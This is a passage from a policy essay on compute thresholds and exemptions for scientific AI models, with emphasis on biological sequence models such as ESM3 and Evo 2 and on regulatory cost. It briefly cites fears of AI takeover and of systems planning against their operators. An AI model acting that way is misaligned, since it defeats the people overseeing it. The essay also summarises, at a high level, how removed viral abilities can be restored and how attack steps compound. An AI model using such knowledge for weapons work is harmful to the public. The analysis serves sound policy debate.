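Aguirre replies that narrow scientific systems are far below the cap. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and GPT-4 was below 10²⁷. Scientific models have since grown, but Evo 2's training compute is still only about 1/440 of the cap. If the training compute of the largest biological models kept growing at its recent rate of roughly 2.2 times a year, it would reach the cap nearly eight years after Evo 2's release. At the faster average rate that Epoch AI measured up to 2023, it would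 take a little under three years. A cap at 10²⁷ therefore does not restrict biological models for now, even without exemptions. Aguirre's reply would not work for a cap at 10²⁴, which the largest biological models have already passed.

### A fast track in a model bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill the Washington group wrote and hoped Congress would adopt. The bill would have created a federal agency to license advanced AI, with a simpler application for some narrow systems.

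According to *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause commentary by the newsletter writer Zvi, the bill would initially impose no duties on systems trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP in their final run. Above that level, the developer would have to register a training plan and test the system every month for dangerous abilities. Systems that had such abilities, or were close to the frontier of AI development, would need separate permits for their hardware, training, weights and deployment.

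The bill's section on permits includes a fast-track form of less than two pages, with relief from application fees. According to Zvi, the bill's examples of what should qualify are self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, tools for finding mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. None of these is biological, so a developer of protein-design models could not count on qualifying.

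Neil Chilson, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, complained that under the bill the agency would govern AI "from weather forecasting to weapons". The Center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the editor of Reason magazine* that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. According to Zvi, the fast track is a shorter procedure in which the developer still files a form and the agency still decides. For a weather service, there would be little practical difference between the fast track and a complete exemption, but the fast track would leave the government with a record of the model.

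### Whether exemptions would defeat the cap

An exemption gives developers a reason to claim they qualify. Zvi raised this problem with the fast track and argued that approval should depend mostly on what a system can do and much less on what its developer says it is for. Including image generators seemed doubtful on those grounds. A company that could not lawfully train a large general model might train one and call it medical technology, so the exemption's effectiveness would depend on how well officials could tell the difference.

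An exemption for narrow models could cause problems even if developers are honest. Aguirre expects that a developer with a fixed amount of compute might spend half on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks, to get superhuman skill in those tasks backed by broad competence. A self-driving car, for example, needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably, even though driving seems like a narrow task. A company with an exemption for self-driving would therefore have a good engineering reason to build something fairly general.

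Some completely narrow models would still weaken a cap. A model that only designed AI chips, for example, would be as specialised as AlphaFold. Yet Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient AI chips, partly because these use less electricity and so make a data centre easier to hide. They could hardly exempt a model built to design such chips. An exemption for all narrow systems would therefore be too broad even for people who fear only loss of control, and a list of approved activities seems safer.

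Scher and colleagues rely mainly on inspection to prevent abuse. A group with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor its use. American and Chinese auditors could work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden research. The version on If Anyone Builds It lets the agency demand copies of a model during training, and halt a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring finds worrying abilities. These powers should help with a project that starts narrow and gradually becomes more general. Testing a half-trained model is easier than predicting its abilities in advance, but an exemption above 10²⁴ would still reintroduce some of the judgement that the cap was meant to avoid.

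The 2024 bill would tie each permit to a particular system. A developer who wanted to add features not included in the original application would have to apply again. This should discourage gradual expansion, but it would also add some paperwork for ordinary updates.

Aguirre's main safeguard is to allow no exemption from the cap. Keep The Future Human also counts the compute behind any larger model that generated a model's training data, so a developer could not train a huge general model, use it to teach a small specialised one, and report only the small one's compute. This is the hardest of the three schemes to abuse, but it can do without exemptions only because its cap is so high. Anyone who wants a cap at 10²⁴ has to either give up some science or trust inspectors to police exemptions.

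### Premises of the lenient position

The case for leniency assumes that the danger comes from generality and autonomy. This is plausible for loss-of-control risk, since it is hard to see how a weather model of any size could plan against the people running it. It is much less plausible for misuse risk, because a protein model can be dangerous without either if a person supplies the goal and the planning. Scher and colleagues include biological weapons among the risks of AI, but they think humanity could probably survive misuse and regard an AI takeover as the greater and less reversible danger. Someone who gave more weight to an engineered pandemic could accept everything they believe about superintelligence and still object to an exemption for biology.

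The model also has to stay narrow. Keep The Future Human warns that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others. Aguirre worries in particular that a very general and capable system could easily become autonomous, which is quite different from a protein model learning to write software. The self-driving example is closer to the case of a narrow model becoming general, because the task itself creates pressure towards generality. A weather model that learns only from atmospheric measurements faces less of that pressure than a medical system that has to understand patients' questions.

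Supporters of an exemption must also believe that important scientific benefits need more compute than the general threshold allows. AlphaFold is poor evidence for this because it achieved so much with little compute. It supports Aguirre's claim that science can flourish under a cap, which weakens the argument for letting science exceed one. Nobody needs an exemption from a 10²⁷ FLOP threshold yet, and the case for one at 10²⁴ has to rest on larger models whose benefits smaller versions could not have provided.

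Finally, other rules have to deal with misuse. The essay's website, Keep The Future Human, concedes that a hard cap "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems". Aguirre proposes strong restrictions on public release, comparable to those on details of nuclear and explosive technology, because anyone with a model's weights can usually remove its safety measures. A lenient training rule therefore depends on strict control of releases. Under the RT-1 duties, an authority could demand a safety case before anyone deployed a dangerous protein model, but only if it knew the model existed, and the developers would have had no duty to report the training run. If they posted the weights online, as is usual in biology, the authority might learn of the model only after other people had copies.

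## Does training compute track danger within biology?

A lower threshold for biology makes sense only if biological models become more dangerous as their training compute grows. Some opponents of the lower threshold would exempt narrow scientific models even if this were true, because they worry about loss of control and leave misuse to other rules. Others agree that some biological models may be dangerous but think compute is a poor way to identify them.

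Heim and Koessler set two conditions for a domain-specific compute threshold. More compute must mean more risk in the field, and the rule must cover few enough developers to be practical. In August 2024, their doubts about biology depended on the kind of model.

They found little established research on scaling laws for tools that do one task, such as AlphaFold 2, and thought data quality mattered much more for these tools than for general-purpose models. These tools also take roughly 100 times less compute to train, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many developers. They thought a threshold could make more sense for sequence models such as ESM3, but research on how those models scale was also scarce. One study they cited, *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) by Serrano and colleagues, found diminishing returns as models grew and a plateau in their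 training error.

### Which abilities improve with scale

Most protein language models learn by predicting amino acids that the developer has hidden in a sequence. Abilities close to this task seem to improve steadily with compute. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* presents three models with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters, each trained on 6.2 trillion tokens. Biohub tested how well each model had learned which amino acids touch once a protein folds. Accuracy rose with compute over several orders of magnitude, and Biohub used experiments on smaller models to predict the larger models' results. It saw no diminishing returns up to 6 billion parameters.

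Protein design also seems to benefit from scale. In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) trained the ProGen3 family of models, the largest with 46 billion parameters, on a curated collection of natural proteins. They made some of the models' designs in the laboratory. Larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of protein families.

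But more training compute does not reliably make models better at predicting the effects of mutations. The usual test is ProteinGym, a public collection of more than 200 experiments in which biologists measured how mutations changed a protein's performance. A model scores 1 if it ranks the mutations in the measured order and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. Scores for several families of protein models level off at around a billion parameters and fall beyond about five billion. Evo 2, which took more compute to train than any of the protein models, ranks near the bottom of the models tested.

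*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the decline. A model scores a mutation by how probable it rates the resulting sequence. This works best when the model gives the natural protein a moderate probability. If that probability is extremely high, nearly every mutation gets a similarly low score, and the scores no longer separate harmful mutations from harmless ones. Hou and colleagues found that larger models tend to give proteins higher probabilities, which can push them out of the useful range.

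A fall in these scores therefore doesn't show that a larger model has learned less. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that further training on laboratory measurements improved models' predictions about mutations, and that larger models gained more from it. Someone who wanted to misuse a model could train it further in the same way, so a plateau in the scores before such training shouldn't reassure regulators much. The decline also begins only beyond a certain size, so it doesn't affect every comparison between models. *ProtLingo* (2026) found that larger models of the standard dense design generally still had the best absolute scores on ProteinGym and other benchmarks.

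More training data does not reliably help models predict the effects of mutations either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models that shared a training method but were trained on different yearly editions of a public protein database, from 2011 to 2024. The models' average scores across 213 ProteinGym experiments rose and fell from year to year, peaking at 0.38. Scores dropped between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained about a billion sequences in that time.

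Laboratory measurements made far more difference. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the language models' output, using a tenth of the results from each experiment, the score rose to 0.52. With four fifths, it reached about 0.675. These scores are somewhat inflated, because mutations at the same position could appear in both the fitting data and the test. Another trial used four experiments that covered almost the same mutations in one well-studied bacterial protein, which also made prediction easier. After fitting to a single experiment, even the model trained on the 2011 database scored about 0.6 on the other three. Without any laboratory data, the models did not reach that score until about the 2020 edition of the database.

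The choice of training sequences can also make up for a smaller model. *Structure-Aligned Protein Language Model* (2025) reports that AMPLIFY, the family that Spinner and colleagues studied, predicted mutation effects about as well as the older ESM2 models at almost half the size. It attributes this to training data that preserved the natural mix of proteins. For *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (2024), Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that repeating a standard database brought diminishing returns or overfitting, in which a model memorises its data instead of learning general patterns. They overcame this by adding more varied proteins from the genetic material in environmental samples.

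Heim and Koessler's condition on scaling is therefore only partly met. Compute is a fair guide to how well a model has learned the patterns in its data, and probably to how well it designs proteins. It is a much worse guide to how well a model predicts the effects of mutations, where a modest set of measurements can improve predictions more than years of additional sequences.

### Scale and viral proteins

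None of these studies looked specifically at abilities relevant to harm. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, comes closest. They trained models of the ESM2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full protein database and others on the same database without its viral proteins. Every model was trained on about 315 billion tokens, so by the usual formula their training compute ranged from about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ to 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

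The largest models used 375 times as much training compute as the smallest. With this increase, the ProteinGym score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained on the full database, but by only 0.071, roughly a third as much, for models trained without viral data. On all other proteins, the two sets of models improved by almost exactly the same amount, about 0.23.

This supports part of the argument for a biology threshold, because more compute produced more ability in a sensitive area when models had the relevant data. It also shows that the number of operations alone is a poor guide to ability, since two models with identical totals differed considerably in what they could do with viral proteins. The difference was larger for bigger models, so data and compute matter in combination.

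The averages make the result look clearer than it is. Anywhere from 13% to 60% of the improvement could plausibly have remained after filtering. Most of the difference came from one family of viruses, and filtering had almost no effect in some other families. In a separate test of how well the models filled in missing amino acids, the effect was greatest for viruses that infect humans but are not among the study's pathogens of concern. The ability to predict mutations is also far from sufficient to cause harm, and vaccine designers want it too.

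The largest of these models used about one eighteenth of the 10²³ training-compute threshold in the 2023 executive order. If the trend continues upwards, models above the threshold would have more ability of this kind, but the ability was already growing well below it.

### The small and large versions of ESM3

ESM3 comes in several sizes, so it is a useful test of what a threshold at 10²³ would catch. EvolutionaryScale, the company that built it, released the weights of one small version and offered the larger ones through an online service. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) tested the models on 46 difficult design problems, in which a protein had to hold particular amino acids in position around another molecule. The last column gives the share of these problems that each model solved within 128 attempts, after further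 training on examples of good and bad designs.

| Version of ESM3 | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²³ | Design problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, standard | 80 billion | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.7% | 19% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, open | 320 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 2.7% | not reported |
| 7 billion parameters | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10²² | 25% | 37% |
| 98 billion parameters | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 1,070% | 66% |

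*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly attributes the figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3. Hayes and colleagues give that figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale". The 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues list would come to only 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even that is too high, because 771 billion is the number of distinct tokens in the whole dataset, and the open version processed only about 320 billion. The confusion is understandable, since EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* quotes the larger number in describing the open version.

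The correction reverses the conclusion about the threshold, because it puts the open model 37 times below 10²³ instead of ten times above it. A reporting duty at 10²³ would have applied to the 98-billion-parameter model, which EvolutionaryScale kept on its own servers behind safety filters, but not to the open model, which anyone could download. Qureshi and colleagues based their risk assessment on the open version because a malicious user could most easily run it.

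The threshold would also have missed the 7-billion-parameter version of ESM3, which was trained with a quarter of the threshold's compute. Hayes and colleagues used this version to produce ESM3's best-known result, a new fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. In the laboratory, it worked about as well as natural fluorescent proteins, though it took longer to start glowing.

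The threshold still has some value. It picks out the most capable version, which solved more than three times as many design problems as the smallest. If EvolutionaryScale had later decided to release that version's weights, a government that had received a report would have known about the model before the release.

The open version also posed less risk than its size alone would suggest, because EvolutionaryScale had removed viral proteins and some proteins from organisms on an official list of dangerous agents and toxins from its training data. Its average score on viral mutations was 0.17, about what a simple table of common amino acid substitutions achieves, compared with 0.28 for a model of the same size and compute trained on all the data. On other proteins the two models scored almost the same, 0.45 and 0.46. Even the unfiltered model did worse on viral proteins than an older statistical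 method that uses no deep learning. A regulator could not have learned from training compute that filtering had weakened the open version on viral proteins, or that the older method outperformed even the unfiltered model on them.

ESM Cambrian's largest model took about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train by the usual formula, and AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*, a copy of the model's documentation, gives 2.37 × 10²³. Biohub has released the model's weights under a licence that allows commercial use, so a duty starting at 10²³ FLOP would have covered at least one model that anyone can download.

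### How many developers a threshold would cover

The number of developers covered by a threshold of 10²³ FLOP looks manageable. Three biological models are known to exceed it (xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Evo 2), and it would also cover the largest ESM Cambrian model and possibly ProGen3. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* gives ProGen3's training data as 1.5 trillion tokens, so a dense model with the same 46 billion parameters would have taken about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. ProGen3 is sparse, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it would be below the threshold if it used less than about a quarter of them.

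Lowering the threshold to catch smaller models creates difficulties for a regulator. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assumed, 16 H100 chips could train the open version of ESM3 in about two days, which many university departments could manage. *Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, drew on a dataset of 480 such models. A threshold low enough to cover the open ESM3 could also cover many of these, most of which have no obvious connection to anything dangerous. A threshold of 10²³ passes Heim and Koessler's test of practicability mainly because it excludes them.

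### Whether biological tools add to real-world risk

A model can become much better at biology without making an attack much more likely, if it doesn't help with the hardest parts of an attack. Qureshi and colleagues summarise a disagreement among researchers about how far this is true. Peppin and colleagues argued in 2025 that current biological tools, though highly capable, are unlikely to increase real-world risk, and that the risk is hard to assess because few robust risk models exist. Brent and McKelvey, and separately Luckey and colleagues, argued in the same year that AI tools are very likely to significantly help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

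Peppin and colleagues were writing about the biological tools of the time, while the others were making a broader prediction about AI. Someone could believe both that a protein model adds little today and that more capable systems, perhaps combined with chatbots, will add a lot.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to treat tools that give an attacker partial help. An attacker would have to complete a series of steps, from forming the intention to releasing a biological agent, and failure at any step could end the attempt. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues count a tool's contribution as meaningful only if it makes a decisive difference by itself. In response, Qureshi and colleagues cite Sandberg and Nelson, who showed mathematically that making several steps easier raises the chance of success even if no single change is decisive.

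If an attack has seven independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt succeeds about 0.8% of the time. A tool that raises the chance of success to 70% on four of the steps raises the overall chance to 3%, nearly four times as high. If one of the other three steps has only a 0.1% chance, the tool still makes success nearly four times as likely, but the overall chance is only about 1 in 17,000. Both sides could accept this calculation and still disagree about whether such a bottleneck exists and how many people would attempt an attack.

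Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps easier, but they describe these judgements as subjective and did not measure anyone's performance with and without the model. They think it would mainly help people with enough biological expertise to use it, although a chatbot with its safeguards removed might narrow the gap between them and non-experts. EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM3, asked technical experts to review the open version before release, and the experts concluded that its benefits greatly outweighed its risks. That version was small and had its viral data removed, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a large unfiltered model.

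None of this work relates risk to training compute. If Peppin and colleagues are right, a biology threshold would mostly produce reports about models that add little risk. That is tolerable for a light reporting duty but hard to justify for a cap. If their opponents are right, the danger could come from small models as well as large ones. Qureshi and colleagues expect the larger versions of ESM3 to do better on harder tasks, but consider the core functions the same in all versions.

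### Data, tests and access as alternatives

Some critics of compute thresholds conclude that narrow models need controls based on something other than compute. A general-purpose model learns from such a broad mixture of data that nobody can predict what it will be able to do, and its compute at least indicates how capable it might be. The developer of a biological model, however, chooses its subject. A regulator who knows which sequences the model was trained on, how it performs on sensitive tasks and who can obtain it learns little more from its training compute. Evo 2 was trained with far more than 10²³ operations but was weak on human viruses, whose genomes its developers had left out. A small model trained on those genomes would fall below the 10²³ threshold and might be more worrying.

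Heim and Koessler anticipated the general form of this argument. They agree that risk estimates and capability tests are better guides to danger than compute, but say that, at least for now, these are too hard to obtain early enough to serve as a first filter. They add that other measures become more important where scaling laws break down and compute becomes a worse guide to risk, which fairly describes parts of biology.

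Their reply is strongest against tests of capability. A developer can test only a model that exists, and forecasts from smaller versions are unreliable for abilities that stop improving with size. Tests can also understate what a model could do with more training. The largest ESM3 model solved 27% of the design problems before additional training on good and bad designs, and 66% afterwards.

The reply has less force against rules based on data, because a developer chooses the training data before the run begins. The biosecurity researchers proposed such rules in *Science* in 2024. The executive order's lower threshold also depended on data, since someone had to decide whether a model used "primarily" biological sequences. A list of sensitive sequences would be more precise, and EvolutionaryScale's procedure suggests that it is feasible. The company compiled lists of viral and otherwise hazardous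 proteins, then used standard software to find and remove more than 10 million similar sequences. Checking a developer's account of its data would be harder, because a cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used but not what the data contained.

Filtering dangerous data out of training is also a weak safeguard once a model's weights are public. Maiwald and colleagues found that the lost abilities could be restored at little cost, even in their largest model. A rule that required only filtering would therefore give limited protection against a determined user, though it would still make the model less useful to a careless or unskilled one.

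Controls on access apply at a later stage. A developer can keep a model on its own servers, screen requests and refuse some users, as EvolutionaryScale did with the larger versions of ESM3. A developer could also confine sensitive knowledge to one part of a model during training. Maiwald and colleagues note that it could then keep the complete model for trusted users and release a version without that part. For misuse, the lack of control before training matters less than Heim and Koessler imply in their reply, because outsiders cannot misuse a model until they obtain it. But the authority still has to learn of the model before its release, which requires some kind of early trigger in a field where most developers publish their weights.

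Compute could still have a minor role in exempting very small models from a rule based on data. Results from Maiwald and colleagues suggest roughly where the cutoff might be. Removing viral data significantly reduced their models' scores on viral mutations only at 650 million parameters and above, or from about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is around a hundredth of the executive order's threshold, and 16 H100 chips could reach it in less than a day. A rule for every biological model above that level would be unmanageable, but one that applied only to models trained on listed sequences might be manageable.

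## What thresholds would cost beneficial science

Training compute is only loosely related to danger in biology, so a threshold there will cover some harmless models. In weather forecasting or materials science, nearly every model above a threshold will be harmless. How much a threshold hinders science depends on how many useful models exceed it and what their developers must then do.

### Scientific models and the five thresholds

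Developers of weather, materials and structure-prediction models rarely publish a FLOP total, but many report which chips they used and for how long. The estimates below use that chip time and assume 40% utilisation, which is typical for language models. Scientific models often use chips less efficiently, so the true figures may be lower. The estimate for MoLFormer-XL instead uses the formula for language models, with generous assumptions about its data.

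| Model | Task | Reported training | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind, 2021) | Protein structure | 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, 11 days | 3 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Structure of proteins bound to other molecules | 256 Nvidia A100 chips, 20 days | 5.5 × 10²² |
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind, 2023) | Weather | 32 TPU v4 chips, 4 weeks | 8.5 × 10²¹ |
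| Aurora (Microsoft, 2024) | Weather and air pollution | 32 A100 chips, 2.5 weeks | 6 × 10²¹ |
| MACE-MP-0 (Cambridge-led group, 2023) | Forces between atoms in materials | 2,600 A100-hours | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| MoLFormer-XL (IBM, 2022) | Properties of small molecules | 47 million parameters, 1.1 billion molecules | Under 10²¹ |

Only the lowest of the thresholds at 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP affects any of these models. AlphaFold 3 used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and GraphCast is so close to 10²² that a utilisation of 50% instead of 40% would put it over. Among the specialised models discussed so far, only the large biological sequence models pass 10²³, and only ESM3 and Evo 2 pass 10²⁴. None comes near 10²⁵. Some of these models are several years old, and newer ones may be larger.

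Language models adapted for science are much bigger. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1, released in 2025, from a general Qwen3 model that uses 22 billion parameters per token and had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. The laboratory trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific, using 28 billion parameters per token. This extra training comes to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, but including the base model's training brings the total to about 5.6 × 10²⁴. For a model like this, whether the base model's training counts matters more than a modest change in the threshold.

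Counting rules could also affect chemistry models. Meta and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built a training set, OMol25, from more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations on molecules, which took about six billion processor core-hours. If each core performed ten billion operations a second, the calculations used roughly 2 × 10²³ operations. If a regulator treated the calculations as synthetic data and counted them toward training compute, even a small model trained on the full set would exceed 10²³ operations.

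### Growth and the Genesis Mission

AlphaFold 3 took about 18 times as much compute as AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind had published just under three years earlier. That is growth of about 2.8 times a year. A structure-prediction model on this trend would have passed 10²³ FLOP around the end of 2024, and would pass 10²⁴ in early 2027, 10²⁵ in 2029 and 10²⁷ in about 2033. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but if it holds, a fixed reporting threshold at 10²³ would start to cover structure prediction almost at once, and a cap at 10²⁴ would begin to restrict it within a few years.

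Weather models show no such growth. Google DeepMind built GenCast after GraphCast to forecast a range of possible outcomes, and trained it in just under five days on 32 newer chips. Even allowing for the faster chips, GenCast used less than a third of GraphCast's training compute.

Governments could change this by paying for larger models. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform for research that combines the government's scientific data with its supercomputers and includes foundation models for particular fields. The priority fields include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, and semiconductors. The order doesn't set a size for the models.

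A month before the order, the department announced plans for Equinox, a machine with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory. At 40% utilisation in the common 16-bit format, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day and 10²⁵ in about 13 days. If the United States joined a treaty with a 10²⁴ cap, it would need exemptions to train one model on the whole machine for much longer than a day. Biotechnology is also on the list of priorities, so the government has committed itself to building models in the field where the case for stricter thresholds is strongest.

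### Reports, delays and bans

A reporting duty takes staff time, and much of the cost is fixed. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 rule would take each company at least 330 hours a year, or $33,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The table compares that sum with the cost of a single training run at the 2024 rental rate that Heim and Koessler used.

| Training compute | Cost of the run | Reporting cost as a share of the run |
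|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | $7,000 | 470% |
| 10²³ FLOP | $70,000 | 47% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $700,000 | 4.7% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $7 million | 0.5% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $700 million | 0.005% |

These shares overstate the burden somewhat, because a research project also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. A short form would also cut the hours. Still, paperwork that a large company would hardly notice at 10²⁵ FLOP could cost a university group several times what it spends on computing at 10²². Duties at 10²² or 10²³ therefore fall mostly on universities, non-profit institutes and start-ups. Duties that begin at 10²⁵ would fall mostly on large firms and government laboratories, because few other organisations will spend millions of dollars on one scientific training run.

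Lawmakers and journalists often judge a law's burden by how the largest companies react. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that the Illinois bill is not very burdensome, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The bill combines outside audits with the same transparency duties as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The companies' endorsement is reasonable evidence about a law that covers only the largest developers, but it provides little evidence about how the same duties would affect a university department, which has no compliance staff.

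Disclosure affects some developers more than others. A university group that plans to publish its model loses little by describing it to an official. A start-up may have to reveal a product it hasn't launched, although confidentiality rules can reduce the harm.

Waiting for approval can be a greater burden than either. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, warned in August 2026 that plans for testing advanced AI would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Fortune's columnist replied that restaurants are heavily regulated too, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 of them. But a laboratory that gives its model away cannot pass its costs on to customers as a restaurant can. One version of the MIRI treaty counts silence as approval after 30 days, and a wait that long would exceed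 GraphCast's entire training run. Researchers usually train a model several times before they get it right, so a developer who needed fresh approval for each large run could lose months.

Secret thresholds add another burden, since a developer cannot plan around a limit it doesn't know. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the Trump administration doesn't intend to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, or the thresholds in it. The companies that agreed to the framework have seen it, but a smaller laboratory would have to guess whether its next model qualified for review.

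A ban deprives science of whatever the missing model would have contributed, and that loss is much harder to estimate. More efficient training methods would partly limit it. By one estimate, the compute a language model needs for a given ability falls threefold each year. If the same rate held for scientific models, one that needs ten times the cap today would fit under it in about two years, so the ban would delay the model rather than prevent it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prevent much of this progress because it also bans research into more efficient training. An exemption for science would therefore matter far more under their treaty than under a cap that allows such research.

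### How much of the benefit needs scale

In weather forecasting, small models have already delivered much of the benefit. GraphCast beat the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, then the leading conventional system, on about 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, with less compute, beat the centre's ensemble forecast (a set of runs that shows the range of possible weather) on 97% of 1,320 measures. Microsoft found that a tenfold increase in Aurora's parameters reduced its error by only about 5%. That improvement could be valuable to people in the path of a storm, but it is small compared with what models below 10²² FLOP had already achieved. Forecasters would lose little for now if models were capped at 10²⁴ FLOP.

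Structure prediction also seems to need less compute than the leading model used. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, an open model with a design similar to AlphaFold 3's. It reached comparable accuracy on several benchmarks with about a quarter of the computing time. But the group was following a published design, and Google DeepMind may have needed the extra compute to find out what worked. A cap could therefore hinder new discoveries more than the reproduction of known results, though both models used far less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

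In materials science, better data brought the largest measured gain. Google DeepMind trained GNoME in rounds, in which the model proposed crystals that might be stable, quantum-mechanical calculations checked them, and the results became training data for the next round. The share of proposals that proved stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. Most of that work was simulation, which a training-compute threshold doesn't restrict unless the regulator counts simulation toward the threshold.

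Protein design is the main exception. The largest version of ESM3 solved far more design problems than the smaller ones, so a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would have held back research, even if a smaller version was enough to produce the new fluorescent protein. This complicates the case for a general exemption for science. Protein design has the best evidence that scale brings benefits, but its models may also be hazardous, and the fields with the most obviously harmless models don't yet need an exemption.

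Exemptions for narrow models also don't address the concerns of people who expect scientific progress to come from general ones. One of them is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls starting out as a biologist in search of treatments for disease and moving to AI in 2014 as the most likely way to speed up that work. If he is right, a cap on general models would set medicine back a great deal, and exempting the successors of AlphaFold would recover only part of the loss. GraphCast and AlphaFold show that narrow models can do excellent work on well-defined problems with plenty of data, but not that they could replace a system able to read the literature and plan experiments.

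### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

In late 2026 the harm a low threshold could do became a matter of public dispute in the United States, but the debate was about start-ups and hardly touched on science. In its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if those developers either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This compute threshold was lower than the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed that bill, it called 10²⁶ an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might escape it.

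A developer would have to publish a safety framework and certify each year that it had complied, issue a risk report every six months, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It would also have to protect its model weights, test its own security, and regularly have an independent evaluator review its risk reports. Developers could remove trade secrets from what they publish. Anthropic concedes that a mature supply of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet, which gives some support to Sacks's worry about queues.

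By October a draft bill was circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson said that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. Sacks attacked it on X on 17 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of his post, which said that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as drafted "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei's essay. EconoTimes reports the argument that well-funded laboratories can absorb fixed costs more easily than smaller firms and independent developers can.

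The argument about fixed costs is sound in general, as the reporting figures above suggest, but it is much weaker against this proposal because of the financial condition, which the EconoTimes article doesn't mention. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats that the rules should apply only to companies above those sums. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies likely to qualify. A university or young start-up would have no duties under the framework, whatever it trained. Sacks's word "eventually" is the stronger part of the objection, since 10²⁵ FLOP gets cheaper every year and successful start-ups grow, although a company with $500 million in AI revenue can afford a compliance office.

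Sacks also argued that the frontier has moved past 10²⁵ FLOP and is now closer to 10²⁷. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's count of only three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026. Both could be right if a few of the largest models are near 10²⁷ and most commercial ones are well below. In that case, a threshold at 10²⁶ would miss many of the models people use, and 10²⁵ looks like a sensible choice for a duty to test and report.

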